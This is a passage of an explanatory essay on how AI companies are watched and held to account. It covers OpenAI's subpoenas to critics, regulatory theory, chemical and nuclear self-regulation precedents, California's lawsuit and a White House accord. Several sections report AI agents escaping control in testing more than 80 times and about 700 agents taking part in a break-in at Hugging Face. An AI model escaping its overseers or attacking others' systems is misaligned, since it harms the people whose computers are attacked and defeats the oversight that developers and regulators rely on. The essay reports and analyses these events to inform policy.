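Until then, the database is more useful as a collection of cases than as a measure of risk. A tester can use it to learn which failures have already happened and check whether a new model repeats them.

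### Who pays the watchers

Unlike evaluators, outside monitors do not depend on access, but they do need funding. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. A gift like that frees a group from needing the AI industry's money, but few groups get one. Most rely on a small number of foundations and donors, and may hesitate to investigate a company those donors like.

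News organisations also have business ties with AI companies. Vox Media signed a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after its site Vox exposed the company's exit agreements. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023. Readers should know about both relationships, though neither shows that a story is wrong, and Vox's reporting was plainly unwelcome to its future partner. A story based on documents deserves more trust than one based on anonymous quotations chosen by a reporter.

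### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also put legal pressure on its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, NBC News reported. The groups included Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers at dinnertime and that they called for private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of his group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the company's restructuring.

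OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He argued that questions about Encode's backers were reasonable because it had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's approach, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

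The explanation justifies part of what OpenAI asked for. Musk was a competitor and an opponent in court, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had reason to ask each group whether it had received money or instructions from him. But it did not need to know which journalists the Midas Project had spoken to, or what Encode had told legislators about an AI safety bill.

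Even a subpoena that leads to nothing is expensive for a group with a handful of staff, which has to hire a lawyer and search its messages. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover his group. The pressure did not silence the group, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 a few months later. The greater damage may be to people who have never spoken publicly, because an engineer thinking of contacting a campaign group now has to consider that the company might later demand to see the message.

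## How disclosures lead to action, and what happens without a regulator

A true and credible warning changes nothing until someone acts on it. Insiders and outside watchers can report what they know to several kinds of recipient, but each recipient lacks something that another has.

### What each recipient can do

The table describes American recipients, except where it mentions Europe.

| Recipient | Expertise | Power to compel documents | Protection for a source | Penalties |
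|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agency | Strong in its own field; the US has none for frontier AI | Usually strong | Strong at the SEC, which must generally keep a whistleblower's identity secret | Fines; in Europe, limits on selling a model |
| State attorney general | Good lawyers, few AI specialists | Can issue subpoenas | Usually confidential, but a trial may reveal the source | Fines and orders, if a court agrees |
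| Legislator | Varies with staff | Strong for a committee's majority, none for other members | Mostly depends on the office's discretion | None directly; hearings and new laws |
| Court | Relies on each side's experts | Strong once a case is under way | Weak, since most filings are public | Damages, orders, jail for defying an order |
| Investor | Financial | Limited rights to inspect company records | Weak | Selling shares, voting out directors, suing |
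| Journalist | Varies | None | Strong under California's shield law; no equivalent federal statute | Bad publicity |

The California attorney general is probably the best choice outside the company for the engineer whose company will run a dangerous test in two weeks. SB 53 can protect the report, and the attorney general can ask a judge for a temporary order to stop the test. A journalist could publish sooner but couldn't stop the test. The judge would want evidence within days, though, so the engineer's report would have to supply most of it.

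Recipients can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026 and revealed internal evidence about how the company had treated its charitable mission. In May, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups cited that evidence in a letter asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement on OpenAI's restructuring (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). The coalition could not have forced OpenAI to produce the evidence, and a private lawsuit could not enforce the state's agreement.

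### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that learns of a problem has to decide how hard to respond. In their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arranged the options as a pyramid, with the ones a regulator should use most often at the bottom:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Suspension of the company's licence
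6. Permanent loss of the licence

In *Responsive regulation*, his own summary of the theory, Braithwaite explains that regulators should normally try the cheaper, gentler steps first and move on only when these fail. Persuasion works better when the company knows what will follow if it refuses. Regulators also need steps in between, because if an agency can only write letters or close a company down, the company may reasonably bet that it will only ever write letters.

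The pyramid suits mistakes that a company can correct, but waiting for persuasion to fail is a bad plan if the first failure could be catastrophic. A regulator might therefore start near the top for a test that could release a dangerous model and near the bottom for a late report.

California can take most of the lower enforcement steps for frontier AI. It can persuade companies, issue subpoenas, seek fines and ask a court for orders. It can't suspend a company's licence, because AI companies don't need one.

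### Why a regulator may need a watchdog of its own

A regulator that can escalate its enforcement may still choose not to. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argued that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also make it easier for the company to capture the regulator, meaning that officials start serving the company's interests. Rotating officials between jobs makes capture harder, but it also breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

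They used game theory to look for a solution. In this simplified version, the company either complies with the rules or evades them in each round, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. The payoffs are invented numbers, with the company's listed first and the regulator's second.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

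If the regulator and the company met only once, each would do better by exploiting the other, and both would end up with 1 point. But they meet repeatedly. Suppose the regulator is flexible until the company evades, and strict from then on. By evading, the company gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later round, so it does at least as well by complying if there is at least an even chance of another round each time.

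Now suppose the company spends 1 point on favours, such as hints about a well-paid job, that are worth 2 points to an official who overlooks evasion. The official gets 2 for overlooking evasion and only 1 for being strict. The company gets 5 − 1 = 4, more than the 3 it gets for complying.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, tripartism, adds a public-interest group with the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and prosecute the company if the regulator doesn't. If the group prosecutes, the company's payoff is 1 instead of 5 and it has wasted a point on favours, so it no longer gains from capturing the regulator.

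The company could try to capture the group as well. Favours to the group would take another point off the company's payoff, leaving 5 − 2 = 3, which is no better than complying. Having to capture a second group would reduce the payoff to 2. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a rival could expose or replace one that had been captured.

A zealous group causes a different problem. If it prosecutes even when the company complies, the company gets 0 for complying and 1 for evading, so it has a reason to evade. This is also why Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. An official who overlooks a trivial paperwork error in return for a much safer laboratory may look captured, but the public benefits from the exchange.

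*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes the proposal for not taking the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough. This is a valid concern in AI, because competition between groups would not help much if they all depended on the same few donors.

Nobody watching American AI companies has all three rights. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but it couldn't see OpenAI's tests, and only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. METR saw a great deal during its investigation at OpenAI but couldn't prosecute. Legislators could come closer to tripartism by giving an approved group access to incident reports and letting it sue if the attorney general did nothing for, say, 90 days.

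### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

AI companies may argue that they can police themselves. The chemical industry tried self-regulation after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

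King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996:

1. They added up each factory's releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
2. They estimated how much a factory of that size in that branch of the industry would normally emit.
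3. They scored each factory on the gap between its actual and expected emissions, then combined the scores for each company.
4. They compared yearly improvement at members and non-members.

The sample covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were dirtier than other companies, even after allowing for their size and products. They also improved no faster, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly, though this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics.

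Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have credited its programme with real progress. But after 1990 the other companies sped up their reductions, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led the public to focus on companies outside it. They also warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look careful.

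Members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier in the study. The data also don't cover accidents or workers' safety, where the programme might have done more. But dirty companies generally improved faster than clean ones, so members should have found it easier to improve, yet they did no better than non-members.

By 2002 the industry had strengthened Responsible Care by adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If so, two academics helped make self-policing stricter. They could do the study only because the law forced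 factories to publish their emissions. No comparable law makes AI companies publish every loss of control during testing.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and rates the plant on what they find. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, which embarrasses those whose plants are badly run.

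Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits this system with a surprising transformation in nuclear safety. The title refers to the operators' shared fate, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires all operators to contribute if the damage from one reactor exceeds its owner's insurance. The engineer and blogger Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

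INPO could also turn to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, show operations improving from 63 to 92, apparently the percentage of its maximum output that a typical reactor could supply. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably better run, but the percentage measures reliability more directly than safety. Stricter NRC rules, better training and experience also contributed, and there was no comparison group of American operators outside INPO, so the evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. Ellis describes self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

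The regulator had faults too. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, the government watchdog group POGO accuses the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The previous autumn, the NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection but let it run for several more weeks. INPO's inspectors hadn't prevented the damage either.

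INPO keeps its reports secret, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking its work. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports from a campaign group that had asked for them. The industry had a regulator and an expert inspector, but not the informed third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. Even so, The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to activists who learned enough engineering to identify faults at particular plants.

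Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But the nuclear utilities mostly had local monopolies and could share a safety improvement without losing customers. If an incident forced OpenAI to stop training for six months, its competitors might gain its customers and staff. AI companies share some of the risk but also benefit from one another's setbacks, which makes them less useful as inspectors.

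### Letters from Congress

The first official responses to the break-in at Hugging Face were near the bottom of the pyramid. On 10 August 2026, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and Anthropic, with 22. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI* that the Democrats asked how agents had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored them, and what Anthropic had changed since its own agents' breaches. They also called for hearings.

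The questions were good because they covered the companies' own monitoring and safeguards, which METR's investigation had left out. But Republicans controlled the House, and individual members of the minority can't issue a subpoena, so the companies could answer vaguely or not at all. When Democrats take control in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to demand the same records, but they will still need technical help to interpret them. METR has already told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

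### California takes OpenAI to court

California climbed higher. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, on 16 November. His complaint makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped.
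- **Public nuisance.** This old legal idea covers conduct that interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as polluting a river. Bonta applies it to tests that endanger other people's computers.

Both claims rest on general laws that existed long before frontier AI. A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

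The complaint's opening summary combines evidence from several kinds of watcher.

| Allegation | Apparent source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | OpenAI's own account |
| About 700 agents took part | Probably the outside investigators, who published the same figure |
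| Agents carried out similar attacks elsewhere | OpenAI and third parties |
| Rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control | A statement by current and former OpenAI staff |

Only the last item visibly came from insiders, and it is a forecast, not evidence of what OpenAI did. Insiders may have contributed more, because a confidential tip could have told Bonta's lawyers what to ask for without appearing in the complaint. But most of the state's evidence seems to come from the company, its victim and outside researchers.

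OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This was the most important fact to emerge, and it came out because the state had the power to ask for it. The rest may include minor cases, but outsiders can't tell without the full list. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A lawsuit can help overcome such a refusal, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records and punish it if it doesn't.

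OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has published far more about the attack than the law required. But if OpenAI made a misleading statement about its own controls, other companies' failures would not excuse it.

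Bonta seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the foundation and the company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state may instead argue that each misleading communication counts as a violation. It used that approach against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models. A court order requiring those changes could matter more than the fine, because OpenAI would have to obey it.

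Other states have sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's June 2026 suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A company that persuades one attorney general to be lenient may still face another, which is some protection against capture.

If OpenAI's admission of 80 incidents becomes the main evidence against it in the suit, another company may count fewer events as losses of control. Treating promptly reported incidents more leniently, as the FAA does with pilots, would reduce this risk.

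### The White House accord

The federal government chose persuasion. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Strong internal controls over their AI systems.
2. Internal audits of those controls.
3. An independent external auditor.
4. A committee of the board that reviews the auditors' reports.

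The accord sets no penalty for ignoring any of this. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to oversee it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

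Supporters say the accord protects innovation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. The voluntary accord also took effect immediately, whereas the Senate's talks on a binding bill had just stalled.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger. Even Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, sounded unsure, saying the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

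The four layers closely resemble how listed companies guard against false accounts. Unlike the accounting system, though, the accord has no prison penalty for executives who knowingly certify false figures and no public board to inspect the auditors.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 companies, many of them competitors | All US nuclear operators, mostly not competing | Six companies, most of them competitors |
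| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Visiting teams from INPO | Internal and external auditors |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | Chief executives and sometimes the regulator | The company's board |
| Worst consequence | Expulsion, which never happened | The regulator can close the plant | None stated |

The accord improves on the early Responsible Care programme by requiring an outside auditor, but it has less backing than INPO had. Whether companies hire auditors by the White House's deadline of 31 December will show how seriously they take the accord. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and never gets one might also face a deception claim from a state attorney general, much like Bonta's. Voluntary promises can acquire some legal force this way, but only if they are specific enough to establish that a company has broken them.

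### Whether voluntary oversight delays the law

Critics worry that voluntary schemes will replace law, because politicians can cite them as a reason not to legislate. A company may sign up to avoid a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a binding law would cost it $100 million a year and voluntary steps $10 million. If signing cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 30%, it saves the company an expected $20 million a year, so signing pays even if the steps make nobody safer.

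The public may still gain. Suppose the law would prevent 60% of serious incidents, and the voluntary scheme would prevent 20% while there is no law.

- Without the scheme, the expected share prevented is 0.5 × 60% = 30%.
- With it, the share is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%.

In this example, the scheme is worth having only if it prevents at least 17% of incidents. If it prevented only 10%, the public would be worse off, with 25% of incidents prevented overall instead of 30%. A scheme that made a law more likely would help even if it prevented few incidents by itself.

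The chemical industry's history gives the critics some support. Basta, writing in the trade press, recounts the argument that Responsible Care began as a defensive move to head off "an avalanche of regulation". AI investors and founders have welcomed the White House's approach for a similar reason. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that those at an industry gathering in San Francisco in October were delighted that the government did not plan to regulate them. But the accord can't have caused the Senate talks to fail, because the chance of a deal before the election had disappeared two weeks before the accord.

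Other evidence suggests that voluntary steps can lead to law. The Biden administration presented the voluntary commitments it obtained from AI companies in 2023 as interim measures before regulation, and an executive order that October imposed some reporting duties. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed a new one that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months* (2026)). Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). At the federal level, the change of president mattered far more than the content of the voluntary commitments.

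California is a better example of preparation. Several developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required large developers to do so. Legislators could see what a framework looked like, and companies that already had one would have struggled to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

The White House accord could prepare for law in the same way, but the auditors' reports go to each company's board, where legislators can't learn from them. The accord also has no end date, so Congress never has to decide whether to replace it or let it lapse. The government could fix both problems by publishing summaries of the audits and setting an expiry date. Congress could also write the four layers into a statute and add penalties. Companies that had kept their promises would face little extra cost, so their response would be good evidence of whether they had signed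 to prepare for a law or to avoid one.
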